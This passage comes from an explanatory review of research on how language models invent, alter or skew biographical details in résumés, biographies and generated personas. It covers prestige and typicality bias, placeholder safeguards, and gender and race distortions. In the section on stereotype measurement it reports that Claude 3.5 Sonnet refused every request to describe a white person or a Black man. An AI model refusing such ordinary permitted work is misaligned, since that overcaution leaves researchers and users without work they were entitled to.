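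Tools could in principle prevent much of this, since a model that can search and replace doesn't have to retype the whole document. But when Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools for reading and writing files and running code, the models' final scores fell by an average of 6 points. The set-up was basic, and the models often wrote out whole files anyway. Newer models are likely to do better on the benchmark. A November 2024 version of GPT-4o had a final score of 15%, and 16 months later GPT-5.4 reached 71.5%.

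### What models invent in résumés

Résumés are the texts closest to biographies that researchers have studied in rewriting experiments. Takano had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite ten fictional résumés for particular job advertisements, after preparing two lists for each résumé: every atomic claim in it, and plausible things it lacked, such as certificates and tools. An LLM judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, then compared each rewrite with the original and the lists.

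Under the ordinary prompt, 58 of the 60 rewrites contained at least one unsupported or altered claim. Of the 408 problems the judge found, 237 were new claims with no basis in the original, 81 were exaggerations, and 57 were items from the list of absent things. Some rewrites also dropped limiting words such as "basic" or "prototype", which turned slight familiarity with a tool into a skill. Takano checked 20 outputs by hand and agreed with the judge on 18. The disputes were over mild embellishments, so the exact totals are less certain than the overall pattern.

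Takano had left names and contact details out of the résumés to protect privacy, but in 6 of the 60 rewrites the model invented a complete header for a person who doesn't exist. Typicality probably explains this better than prestige, because nearly all résumés begin with a name, and having one doesn't make a candidate more impressive.

Other invented details came from a related field. One résumé combined design with web development, and the model gave its owner the title "Design Engineer", which appeared nowhere in the original. The model turned marketing experience into employer-branding strategy when the job advertisement asked for such experience. It also turned the legal practice of a German lawyer, who had worked in localisation (adapting texts for other countries) as well, into leadership of localisation programmes.

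Four of the ten résumés combined two specialities, and the models altered more roles and responsibilities when the specialities were further apart. Over 12 rewrites of each résumé, the counts were 12 for design and web development, 13 for recruiting and marketing, 23 for graphic design and IT management, and 36 for law and localisation. With only one résumé at each distance, this could be a coincidence. But the four also averaged more problems per rewrite than the six conventional résumés (7.92 against 6.12), which is consistent with models handling unusual careers worse.

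*Grounded Optimization* covers errors about technology. Its experiments used 25 synthetic résumés, five job advertisements meant to provoke errors, and three small, now old models: GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Without safeguards, the models made between 2.48 and 5.36 detectable errors per résumé. Some were anachronisms. For example, a model gave a bank analyst who left the job in 2019 experience with vector database search, which the paper dates to 2022.

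Between 79% and 89% of the errors introduced a rival company's cloud-computing products. One candidate had managed data with Amazon's AWS Glue and Athena, and the rewrite replaced them with Microsoft's Azure Data Factory and Synapse Analytics. This substitutes one fact for another but doesn't obviously add prestige, because neither company's products outrank the other's. The paper attributes such swaps to job advertisements that mention several cloud providers. The percentage is also high partly because the researchers' software had a list of 257 cloud services but no comparable list for other categories, such as universities.

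### Changed schools and employers

Apparently nobody has published an experiment that counts how many universities or employers a model changes when it rewrites correct biographies. The nearest count is in *Grounded Optimization*, where one detector flagged altered company names and heavily altered job titles, but none checked schools. Across 42 jobs, without safeguards, the detector flagged no changes for GPT-4.1 nano, eight for GPT-4o mini and four for Llama 3.1 8B. The paper doesn't report company and title changes separately. Two flagged cases from another run were reworded titles, such as "Lead Data Analyst" for "Senior Data Analyst", and the paper describes both as probable false alarms.

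Takano's lists label credentials separately from skills and job duties, so they could show how many credentials changed, but the paper doesn't give that number. It reports that the model preserved 97.6% of the original claims under the ordinary prompt. The judge accepted any wording that kept the substance of a claim, and Takano suspects it was lenient. Even so, the figure suggests that the model mostly added to the résumés and seldom replaced what was there.

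There is weak evidence that models can reword a résumé accurately when that is all they have to do. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) built a test of résumé screening by having Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write résumés and reword some of them without changing the qualifications. The researchers checked 80 pairs by hand, including 26 reworded ones, and removed four with minor errors. They did this as quality control for the test, and 26 pairs are too few to rule out an error rate of about one in ten, even if all 26 had been accurate. Models had also written the original résumés, which therefore probably contained few unusual facts for a model to make more typical.

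These results make it likely that a changed university is much rarer than an added skill or an exaggerated duty. They also show that having the right facts in the prompt doesn't guarantee an accurate rewrite. They don't give a rate for changed universities, and neither the 97% of Takano's rewrites with a problem nor the 25% loss in DELEGATE-52 should be used as one, because both measure other things.

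These studies also do not show that changed credentials would lean toward prestige. The essays shifted in a shared direction in style and argument, while the résumés shifted toward whatever the job advertisement asked for, which may or may not be prestigious. An ordinary biography comes with no advertisement, so the model might invent less, or invent different things.

### Rules, reviewers and fixed sections

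Besides testing the strict rules in the prompt, Takano had a human reviewer correct rewrites from the ordinary prompt against the list of true claims. Takano also ran the ordinary prompt on a newer model, Claude Fable 5, once for each of the 20 résumé-and-advertisement pairs.

| Condition | Rewrites with at least one problem | Problems per rewrite | Rewrites that implied a missing qualification from the advertisement | Invented identities |
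|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 97% | 6.80 | 47% | 6 of 60 |
| Strict rules | 50% | 0.92 | 5% | 0 of 60 |
| Ordinary prompt, then human review | 75% | 2.82 | 2% | 0 of 60 |
| Ordinary prompt, newer model | 90% | 4.65 | 11% | 0 of 20 |

The strict rules did better than the reviewer on most counts, even though the reviewer had a list of the true claims. The reviewer caught every invented identity, but only about 55% of the dropped qualifiers and of the claims with no basis in the original. The review also introduced a problem into one clean résumé. Takano was the only reviewer, so another person might have done much better or worse. Most users have no such list. People reading their own biography would probably notice a wrong university, but a recruiter or conference organiser handling a stranger's biography would have no reason to doubt it.

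Nobody has yet tested the rules and the review together, though they seem to catch different errors. With the rules, the model stopped dropping qualifiers, while the reviewer was slightly better at catching claims that the advertisement had prompted.

*Grounded Optimization* combined five safeguards. The prompt listed the years when various technologies appeared. It also told the model not to change a school's name, its location or the degree, or invent companies. After each rewrite, software checked for newly added cloud providers and restored the original if it found any. Another check counted the jobs and bullet points to make sure none had disappeared. Finally, a second model accepted or rejected the result.

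With all five in place, errors fell to between 0.04 and 0.24 per résumé. Part of that drop is circular, because the same software removed and counted the foreign cloud products. The count of anachronisms, which doesn't have this flaw, fell by 50–95%.

Even without the other safeguards, the rules in the prompt brought GPT-4.1 nano down to zero detected errors when the temperature, a setting for how much chance enters the choice of words, was at its lowest. Takano's rules left problems in half the rewrites. The results probably differ because the two experiments measured errors differently. Takano's judge looked for any unsupported claim, while the detectors in *Grounded Optimization* looked for four specific kinds of error and would have missed, for example, an invented certificate.

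A simpler safeguard is to have the model leave the facts unchanged. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, needed machine-written versions of 2,245 real résumés for a study of automated screening. They had the models write only the summary at the top and kept the applicants' own education and work history sections, because they feared a model would introduce errors there. This protects a résumé well, since most of its facts are in separate sections. The summary can still contain a false claim, but it will then contradict the section below it. A biography is harder to divide this way because its facts are in the sentences the user wants rewritten.

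### Placeholders

A program can protect the names in running prose by taking them out before the model sees the text. It replaces each one with a code and keeps a private table of which code stands for which name. The invented biography of Ana Petrov would become:

> PERSON1 studied geology at SCHOOL1 and left a doctoral programme after two years. She maps landslides for EMPLOYER1.

The user sends this version to the model and asks it to leave the codes unchanged. The program then looks up each code from the rewrite in the table and replaces it with the original name.

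When a placeholder such as SCHOOL1 replaces a university's name, the model can't misquote the name because it hasn't seen it. The model could still write "Stanford" from memory where SCHOOL1 should be, but a simple program can detect that SCHOOL1 is missing from the rewrite. This catches the substitution without the automated fact checks that a full comparison of the two texts requires.

The method comes from research on privacy, where the aim is to keep names from the company that runs the model. *A General Pseudonymization Framework for Cloud-Based LLMs* (2025) describes the basic procedure, which is to replace the names, send the text and swap the names back. Using another real name as the stand-in can introduce errors. If the program replaces Portland State with Hull, for example, the model may change Hull to Oxford. The program then finds no Hull to swap back, and unless it also checks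 for missing stand-ins, Oxford stays in the biography. A meaningless code such as SCHOOL1 is safer because it has no better-known counterpart for the model to substitute.

Restoring the names can also fail, because models sometimes alter a code, leave it out or make up a new one. *PromptGraph* (2026) describes a system that restores a name only if the code matches an entry in the table and passes further checks. The system leaves any other code unresolved, so a damaged code is not replaced with the wrong name.

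*Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) tested the full round trip. In Russian texts, about 98.6% of all placeholders came back correctly on a strict measure, but only 93.5% of those for people's names did. Russian surnames change their endings with the grammar of the sentence, and the software sometimes chose the wrong form. University names in English don't change this way, so they should be easier to restore.

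None of the three appears to have tested whether placeholders reduce the number of changed facts in a biography. There are also many changes that placeholders can't prevent. Suppose the model returns this:

> A distinguished geologist, PERSON1 trained at SCHOOL1, a leading research university, and maps landslides for EMPLOYER1.

Every code is intact, so the program will restore every name correctly. But the rewrite leaves out the abandoned doctorate, calls Petrov distinguished and praises a university whose name the model never saw. The model can also change degrees, dates and job titles unless they have codes too, but a text made up mostly of codes gives it little information to use in the rewrite.

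A model can also put the right codes in the wrong places. If someone took a first degree at SCHOOL1 and a doctorate at SCHOOL2, the model may swap the two. Both codes are still present, so a check for missing codes would miss the error, and the finished biography would name the wrong university for each degree.

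## What models add when no source text is supplied

Without a biography to copy, a model has to recall every university, employer and award from its training or make it up. A 2024 study of invented people comes closest to measuring prestige in this situation. Two 2026 studies check what models write about real people, but they mostly count errors without measuring whether those errors lean toward the prestigious or the typical.

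### Elite universities in invented technology workers

Ranjan and Gupta (2024), in *Evaluation of LLMs Biases Towards Elite Universities*, had GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Sonnet and the Gemini of the time invent employees of Microsoft, Meta and Google. Newer models have long since replaced all three. The prompts covered six jobs, from software engineer to vice-president, and each asked for a university. Each model produced 144 personas, for a total of 432. Ranjan and Gupta counted how often Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Harvard appeared, then looked up the same universities among the companies' staff on LinkedIn.

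Their headline result is that elite universities appeared 72.45% of the time in the personas and 8.56% of the time on LinkedIn. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the two numbers as a share of the models' "suggestions" and a share of "real enrolment". But the 8.56% describes employees of three companies, not students, and the 72.45% isn't a share of anything. It comes from this formula:

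score = number of times an elite university appears / number of personas.

In 144 personas per model, ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5) mentioned universities such as Stanford and MIT 168 times (116.67%), Claude 105 times (72.92%) and Gemini 40 times (27.78%). The rate can exceed 100% because a persona with a bachelor's degree from Stanford and a master's from MIT counts twice.

The LinkedIn figure is also a poor match for the personas, because a third of them held senior jobs, whereas real companies employ far more engineers than vice-presidents. On LinkedIn the elite figure was 6.96% for entry-level staff, 16.58% for the middle level and 22.87% for senior staff, so the overall 8.56% mostly reflects the entry level. Weighting the three levels equally, to match the personas, raises it to about 15.5%, which makes the models' score 4.7 times the LinkedIn figure instead of 8.5 times.

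Even the 8.56% is uncertain. The separate LinkedIn figures for the four universities add up to 6.30%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. It also doesn't mention filtering by country, although all three companies employ many engineers outside the United States, and graduates of these universities are probably rarer among those engineers.

The paper doesn't report how many personas had at least one elite degree, but the number of mentions implies a minimum. If no persona has more than three degrees, ChatGPT's 168 mentions belong to at least 56 of its 144 personas, or 39%. The table gives the minimum for each career level, calculated the same way.

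| Career level | LinkedIn figure | ChatGPT, at least | Claude, at least | Gemini, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 7.0% | 37.5% | 25.0% | 6.3% |
| Middle | 16.6% | 37.5% | 18.8% | 12.5% |
| Senior | 22.9% | 43.8% | 31.3% | 10.4% |

The true shares are almost certainly higher, since few software engineers have three elite degrees. ChatGPT's shares therefore still clearly exceed LinkedIn's. Claude's also exceed them, though only narrowly at the middle level. Whether Gemini's do depends on how many of its personas had more than one elite degree. If none did, its shares were 19%, 33% and 31%, all above LinkedIn's.

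The effective sample is smaller than 432 because one prompt asked for a table of 15 people at once, so about six replies produced 90 of each model's 144 personas. A table of 15 people probably repeats a university less often than 15 separate replies would. Another 18 personas per model came from a prompt that asked for other colleges to reduce the bias. Both prompts may have lowered the elite count, but the paper doesn't give separate results for them.

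The four universities are both prestigious and typical, so it is harder to tell which quality the models favoured, but the figures for MIT and Berkeley hint at prestige. On LinkedIn, Berkeley was nearly three times as common as MIT, but ChatGPT named the two about equally often and Claude named MIT more often. Compared with LinkedIn, Claude over-represented MIT by a factor of 25 and Berkeley by a factor of 6. If the models had only exaggerated what was typical of the real workforce, Berkeley would have stayed well ahead.

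That is evidence that the models aren't following what is typical among actual employees. They could still be following what is typical in text, because writers may mention MIT more often than its number of graduates would suggest. Counting some ordinary universities would have helped. Prestige would be a poor explanation if the University of Washington, which is close to Microsoft's headquarters, had been just as over-represented.

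### Looking for the same tilt in newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated this count on newer models. *Prestige over merit* (2025) comes close. It had GPT-4.1 nano invent 8,000 academic profiles, each with the university that awarded the doctorate. But the prompt gave the academic's current institution and its prestige level, so the result can't show which university the model would have chosen without that information. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), a large audit of invented workers, covers race and gender.

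The closest newer evidence is about jobs. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) had eight models from the GPT, Llama and DeepSeek families invent people for simulated chatrooms. Professionals, such as engineers and teachers, make up 10.4% of the world's workforce but made up between 26.6% (DeepSeek Reasoner) and 62.2% (Llama 4) of the invented people. Farm, fishery and unskilled workers make up 40.2% of the real workforce but never more than 6.4% of the invented one.

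Books have the same skew. Bian and colleagues counted job names in Google's collection of digitised books and found that professionals accounted for 52.2% of the mentions, while farm, fishery and unskilled workers accounted for 1.7%. This is consistent with models learning the skew from text, but doesn't prove it. Some over-represented jobs were not prestigious. Clerical workers made up 15.4% of the roles from Llama 3.3, three times their real share.

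The world's workforce is a demanding comparison, because professionals are a larger share of workers in rich countries, where much of the training text probably comes from. The choice of comparison can change the result. In *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, Song and Hong (2026) compared a million Korean personas with official statistics on sex, age and province. The largest possible gap for any group was 1.81 percentage points against the population register for April 2026, but 0.56 points against the 2024 census of Korean nationals.

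Both gaps are small because the personas' makers built the demographic attributes from official data and used a language model only for the descriptions. In *PersonaFactory* (2026), a bank of 743,010 generated personas, the developers balanced gender but not education, and the personas were more educated than a representative population. A developer who wants realistic universities could also draw them from real statistics and put them in the prompt. Song and Hong didn't examine education, so their result doesn't show how well this would work.

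Models can also imply a privileged background without stating a credential. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025) trained classifiers on real college admissions essays and applied them to essays by older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The classifiers attributed 74–90% of the machine-written essays to applicants with college-educated parents, compared with about half of the real ones. But they judged 85% of GPT-3.5's essays and 93% of Claude 3 Haiku's to be typical of students with below-median grades.

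The stock characters in models' fiction aren't prestigious. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) found that two-thirds of the stories it collected from mostly small models contained at least one of a lighthouse, a keeper or a character called Elias. Other common professions were clockmaker, fisherman and librarian. *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports that models often reuse the names Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen when they invent experts. Neither name signals high status. A general preference for prestige would not produce so many lighthouse keepers. It seems more likely that models choose whatever is typical of the kind of text the user asked for, and that a Stanford degree is typical of a technology executive's profile.

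### A year of invented memories

Claims about a real person can be checked. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, Renze (2026) checked those in a book about her own life. Renze, an early employee of the note-taking company Evernote, used ChatGPT in July and August 2025 to draft 366 first-person anecdotes, one for each day of a leap year. She gave the models (GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini-high) a template, two sample entries with some personal facts, and a quotation for each day, but not her memoirs or other records. No human ghostwriter could have produced 366 true anecdotes from that material, so a high failure rate was almost inevitable.

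In July 2026 an LLM judge, made up of Claude-based agents, compared the main scene of each entry with Renze's two memoirs, her published writing, transcripts of her talks and other records.

| Verdict | Meaning | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The records support the scene | 12 |
| Weak | Real person or setting, but an unsupported scene | 227 |
| Unverified | Nothing in the records matches | 108 |
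| Contradicted | The records show that something is false | 19 |

Renze's main figure is that 354 of the 366 days, or 96.7%, failed verification, but only the 19 contradicted days, or 5.2%, were shown to be false. Memoirs don't cover every conversation or bad night at work, so a few of the other 335 scenes may have happened, though the models had no information about them. The 12 that passed were mostly well-documented parts of her career, such as joining Evernote as its eighth employee.

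The entries repeatedly gave Renze children she doesn't have, a car accident in adulthood (her real one happened in her teens) and an inflated role at Evernote. She counted each error on up to five days. These counts are upper limits because she used keyword searches, and the search for the adult accident also picked up an entry that correctly described the teenage one.

The judge also flagged her education as wrong in three entries, but Renze confirmed the same day that it was real. This mistake is serious in a study of credentials because the study would count a real degree as an invented one.

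To check the labels, Renze had two raters from a different model family each judge a sample of 60 days. On whether a scene was verified, they agreed with the original judge on 57 and 59 days. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds because nearly every day fails. The rater with 59 agreements (98%) didn't verify a single scene.

Agreement on the four verdicts was lower, at 63% and 82%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.39 and 0.57. Most disagreements were between "weak" and "unverified". In one entry, for example, Renze worked 80-hour weeks at Evernote. The employer is real, but the hours appear nowhere in her records, and the rubric doesn't specify whether naming a real employer is enough for "weak". The number of contradictions is also uncertain. One of the raters found six in its sample where the original judge had found two, and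 they agreed on only one. Renze herself ruled on only four items, and no other person has rated a sample.

Newer models did no better with the same inputs. In August 2026 Renze had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 each write entries for 60 of the days, and all 120 failed. When GPT-5.4 also received passages from her records and an instruction to use only what they supported, 50 of 60 entries still failed.

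The experiment shows that a model asked for an anecdote will often invent one even when told not to invent events. The 83.3% figure does not measure how often a model with someone's full records would fail. The model got only six passages of three lines each, which a program chose because they shared words with the day's quotation, and such passages may not contain a story. The raters worked from passages found in a similar way, so a true scene could fail because the search had missed the evidence for it.

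### One researcher's biography

A more ordinary request is for a short biography. In *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026), the software researcher Martin Monperrus sent models the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and marked the errors himself. He isn't widely known, and he has no known namesake, so models can't easily confuse him with someone else. He collected one answer per model through the companies' APIs between April 2025 and February 2026. The abstract gives the number of models as 29, but the results table lists 33.

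| Errors | Models |
|---|---|
| 0 | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 2 | GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 1B |
| 4 | Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro preview, Grok 3, o1-mini, DeepSeek V3.1 |
| 5 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Molmo 2 8B |
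| 7 | GPT-4, o4-mini, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek R1 |
| 8 | Kimi K2 |
| 9 | Grok 4 |
| 10 or more | gpt-oss-20b |

The table counts the errors in each answer, but the longest answer was eight times as long as the shortest. The shortest, from GPT-5 nano, had no errors, and the longest, from gpt-oss-20b, had the most. Monperrus doesn't give the number of claims in each answer, which we would need to calculate error rates. A model can also avoid errors by stating very little. Qwen3-235B, which isn't in the table, replied that there was no widely recognised person of that name and gave no biography.

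Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5 made no errors in August 2025, GPT-5.1 made two in November, and GPT-5.2 made none in December. Each model gave only one answer, so differences this small could be chance.

A model can make errors like these without any preference for prestige. Kalai and colleagues argue mathematically that models will get some arbitrary facts wrong, such as birthdays, because no pattern predicts them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The researchers argue that later training often fails to fix this because many tests give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing scores better. Where a little-known person did a postdoc is probably a fact of this kind.

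Error rates also depend heavily on how well known the subject is, so Monperrus's results can't be applied to other people. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 who wrote 9,108 academic papers. For each paper, they combined the true and generated names and calculated the share that appeared in only one of the two lists. That share was above 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for highly cited ones.

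### Were the errors flattering?

Monperrus doesn't publish the full answers or rank the institutions, but in a few cases he lists both the true institution and the wrong ones. For example, he took his doctorate at the University of Rennes 1, but Qwen3-32B gave Lille and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave Bordeaux. All three are large French public universities, and neither wrong answer is obviously more prestigious than Rennes.

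His postdoctoral position was at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany. The models instead named McGill (Gemini 3 Pro preview), the French research institute INRIA (Grok 4), Lille and Rennes (both DeepSeek R1) and Gothenburg (DeepSeek V3.1). Only McGill is clearly above Darmstadt in general university rankings. Most of the wrong answers are places where one would expect to find a French computer scientist, which suggests that the errors lean toward the typical more than the prestigious.

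Among the other models, GPT-4o gave him a post at Paris-Saclay and o1-mini gave him one at the Swiss university EPFL, both highly ranked. We can't calculate a prestige shift because the paper doesn't say which true post each one replaced.

The honours the models invented for him were all flattering. Grok 4 said he was a Distinguished Scientist of the ACM, the main professional society for computing, and three models said he had a grant from the European Research Council. But models with no preference for prestige would also invent flattering honours, because biographies list the prizes people win and hardly ever those they lose.

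The only recurring error in Renze's audit that is clearly about status is the inflated role at Evernote. The paper gives neither the true role nor the inflated one, and none of the five days it lists for this error is among the 19 contradicted days. Those 19 include impressive inventions, such as a keynote speech in Antarctica and voyages across oceans, but also the adult car accident and medical treatment she never had. Both the achievements and the misfortunes suit a book of inspirational anecdotes, where drama matters more than credentials.

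The evidence for a tilt toward prestigious universities therefore comes from invented people and 2024 models, and typicality could explain much of that tilt. The 2026 studies show that models often make things up when they describe real people from memory, but the few wrong degrees and positions that can be checked are not clearly more prestigious than the real ones.

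## How the distortions differ by gender, race and occupation

A chatbot changes how people compare with one another when it gives men longer careers than women or leaves a woman's illnesses out of a summary. If it made everyone's biography equally grander, their relative standing would stay much the same. No study appears to have counted, group by group, how often chatbots change people's universities or job titles. Researchers have instead measured the ages, jobs and incomes of invented people, and the tone and omissions of texts based on a source.

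### Invented résumés for men and women

In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés in June 2024, 20 for each combination of 32 names and 54 occupations. Each prompt gave a name and an occupation and asked for a date of birth, education with a graduation date, years of relevant experience and a list of skills.

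The names came from Armstrong and colleagues' earlier hiring audit. Each gender had four Hispanic, four Asian, four Black and four white names, and the male and female sets were as similar as possible in popularity, familiarity and perceived age. Perceived age matters most here, because if the women had been called Madison and the men Gary, the model could have given the women later birth dates just for having younger-sounding names.

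Even with matched names, the women on the résumés were on average 1.6 years younger than the men in the same occupations. They had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience.

The model also wrote 2,700 résumés from a prompt with no name. Compared with the people on these résumés, applicants with women's names were younger and less experienced, and those with men's names were older and more experienced. Both kinds of name therefore shifted the result, which comparing only men with women could not have shown. In another condition, the model chose each applicant's gender, and the men were again older, by 1.3 years, so the gap doesn't depend on the 32 names.

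Taken together, the résumés are skewed, because men and women in the workforce show no systematic age difference in US Census data. Guilbeault and colleagues found the same skew in the kind of material that models learn from. On the film database IMDb, for example, female celebrities were 6.5 years younger in their pictures than male ones. Typicality is therefore a plausible cause of the skew in the résumés, though the experiment doesn't test it.

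The team then gave the résumés back to GPT-4o mini and asked it to score each from 1 to 100 for quality and fit with the job. Older applicants scored higher, and age helped men more than women. Older men scored highest, which is the result the team emphasizes, but among young applicants women scored higher than men. The effects were small. Each year of age added about 0.04 points on average, so the 1.6-year gap alone would change a score by less than a tenth of a point.

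The résumés were supposed to include education, so many of them probably name a university, but the paper analyses only the graduation dates. Counting the universities by gender would be an easy way to find out whether prestige differs too.

### One profile per occupation

*Generating the Modal Worker* asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium to create personas for 41 occupations. The prompt named only an occupation in the United States, and the model supplied the person's gender, ethnicity, age, salary and a short biography. The paper reports over 1.5 million personas, although 10,000 per occupation from each of three models and 1,000 from DeepSeek would total about 1.27 million. The researchers compared the personas with official US workforce figures for 2023.

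They separate two kinds of distortion, which this invented example illustrates:

| Job | Real share of women | After compression | After a uniform tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100% | 70% |
| B | 60% | 100% | 50% |
| C | 40% | 0% | 30% |
| D | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 40% |

Compression gives everyone in a job the gender of its majority. It removes all the men from jobs A and B and all the women from jobs C and D, but the average share of women stays at 50%, so a researcher who looked only at the average would find no bias. A uniform tilt lowers the share of women by ten percentage points in every job but keeps both genders in each.

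The models mostly compressed the mix of genders within occupations. In the median occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave all personas the same gender, while GPT-4 gave 99% of them the same gender and Gemini 89%. Entropy, which is 1 when two genders are equally common and 0 when there is only one, averaged 0.66 in the real workforce but between 0.15 and 0.45 in the models' output. The theory of typicality bias predicts this compression for invented people.

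But the single profile did not always match the real majority. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the model reversed the real majority, and in 20 of those it made a mostly male job mostly female. About 23% of American chefs are women, yet all four models produced mostly female chefs. Gemini made 85% of software developers women, when the real share is 20%. Typicality can't easily explain these cases. The paper suggests that they come from developers' efforts to make the output more diverse.

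To measure tilt and exaggeration separately, the researchers fitted a regression of roughly this form for each group:

logit(share in the output) = α + β × (real share − real share in the median occupation),

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). The intercept α gives the model's share in the median occupation, so it measures tilt. The slope β measures how steeply the model's share rises with the real one. A slope that is too steep means that the model exaggerates existing differences between jobs. For women in GPT-4's output, α is −0.13, which converts to a share of about 47%. The real share in the median occupation is about 36%, so the tilt is roughly +11 points.

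| Tilt in the median occupation, in percentage points | GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 | Mistral-medium | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +10.7 | −7.6 | +6.9 | +9.1 |
| White workers | −23.7 | −44.3 | −34.6 | −17.7 |
| Black workers | −10.9 | −10.8 | −11.1 | −10.6 |
| Hispanic workers | +4.7 | +6.8 | +12.5 | −0.5 |
| Asian workers | −2.8 | +12.6 | −4.1 | −3.7 |

The figures for Black workers are the most consistent. Black workers make up about 11% of the median occupation, so a tilt of −11 points removes almost all of them. White workers lose more points but remain common in many jobs.

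The models exaggerate the share of Asian workers in particular occupations rather than favoring them in general. On a simple average over all occupations and models, they are over-represented by 12 points, but much of that comes from a few extreme cases, such as Mistral's biologists (87 points too high) and DeepSeek's librarians (82 points too high). In the median occupation, three of the four models under-represent Asian workers.

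It is unclear whether the models over-represent or under-represent women. Women are slightly over-represented in the simple average and in three of the four single-model regressions, but the regression that pools all four models gives a tilt of −6.1 points, and the paper doesn't reconcile these results. The evidence for compression is much stronger than the evidence for any tilt for or against women.

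The personas also came with salaries, which are a direct measure of status. In the occupations with enough data, the median gap in actual pay was $7,592 a year in favour of men. The gap was zero in three of the models and $750 in Gemini, so the models seem to have set salary by job, and they did not always give women the lower status. Race was linked to status through the jobs the personas were given. Across the four models, the share of housekeepers who were Hispanic was about 48 percentage points too high.

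These results all come from one fixed prompt. A request for "a random engineer" might well give more variety than a request for a profile of an engineer, but the researchers didn't test this.

### When the model chooses the job and the social class

The audit gave the model an occupation and had it generate a person. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (Wang, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) instead asked for a 200-word description of, for example, "a Hispanic man", and had the model fill in his occupation, social class, religion, politics and sexual orientation. Other prompts gave only a name that suggested the group, such as Juan. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and Command R+, which the paper describes as their companies' flagship models as of August 2024.

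The study scores each model in two ways. Its stereotype score compares groups with one another. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q / M), where M is the average of P and Q.

For social class, P might be the shares of upper-, middle- and lower-class people among the women, and Q the shares among the men. Wang and colleagues find the pair of groups with the largest divergence by gender, then do the same by ethnicity and by age, and average the three results. Their deviation score compares the output with US statistics instead:

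deviation score = number of statistically significant differences / number of tests.

The two scores can differ widely, as they did for GPT-4o mini on politics. Given only names, the model assigned liberal politics to nearly everyone, whatever their gender, race or age. Because it treated the groups almost identically, its stereotype score was only 0.007. Its deviation score was 0.889, since it was wrong about nearly all of the groups.

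Neither score shows the direction of an error, so a model that made one group too rich would score the same as a model that made it too poor by a similar amount. The deviation score also depends on sample size, because a small gap is more likely to be significant among the 500 descriptions per gender than among the 50 per ethnic group. Because the stereotype score uses the largest gap, it will usually be above zero even when the groups differ only by chance.

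When the prompt stated the group, GPT-4o mini described 38% of Hispanic people and 14% of Black people as lower-class, but no white or Asian people. It described 12% of Asian people and 6% of white people as upper-class, but no Hispanic or Black people. These results clearly favor white and Asian people, though each group had only 50 descriptions.

Other models showed different patterns. Command R+ made 90% of the white people it generated upper-class. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 42% of the Black people upper-class, its highest share for any racial group. But it refused every request for a white person or a Black man, so its figures can't be used to compare racial groups.

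The link between gender and occupation also reversed between models. "Teacher" was the most common job for men in GPT-4o mini's output and for women in Llama's, at 54% in both. Command R+ most often gave women the job of chief executive (18%) and men the job of lawyer (30%). Claude's output varied greatly with the wording of the prompt. Claude gave the job of engineer to 80% of people described as women, but to only 22% of people with women's names.

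The names for ethnic groups also had a flaw that a matched set might have avoided. The team chose names that were highly specific to one group among babies born in New York City. Each of the four models described 72% to 82% of the people with "white" names as Jewish, and Llama described 24% of them as rabbis. The names were probably common in the city's Jewish families. Any comparison with the other groups therefore mixes race with religion.

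### Reference letters based on a biography

By starting from a source text, researchers can change a person's gender while keeping the career the same. Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) did this in an early study, *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*. They made a male and a female version of biographies from Wikipedia, gave these counterfactual pairs to the ChatGPT of the time and to Alpaca, a small open model, and asked for reference letters. After removing failed outputs, they had 6,028 letters from ChatGPT and 4,228 from Alpaca.

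Software then classified each sentence as formal or informal, positive or negative, and "agentic" or "communal". Agentic sentences present someone as a leader or achiever, while communal ones stress warmth and helpfulness. Both models used more agentic sentences for men. One pair of letters based on the same biography described the woman as "great to work with" and the man as "a standout in the industry". ChatGPT's letters were also significantly more positive for men, and Alpaca's were significantly more formal. The differences in formality for ChatGPT and in positivity for Alpaca fell just short of the usual threshold for significance.

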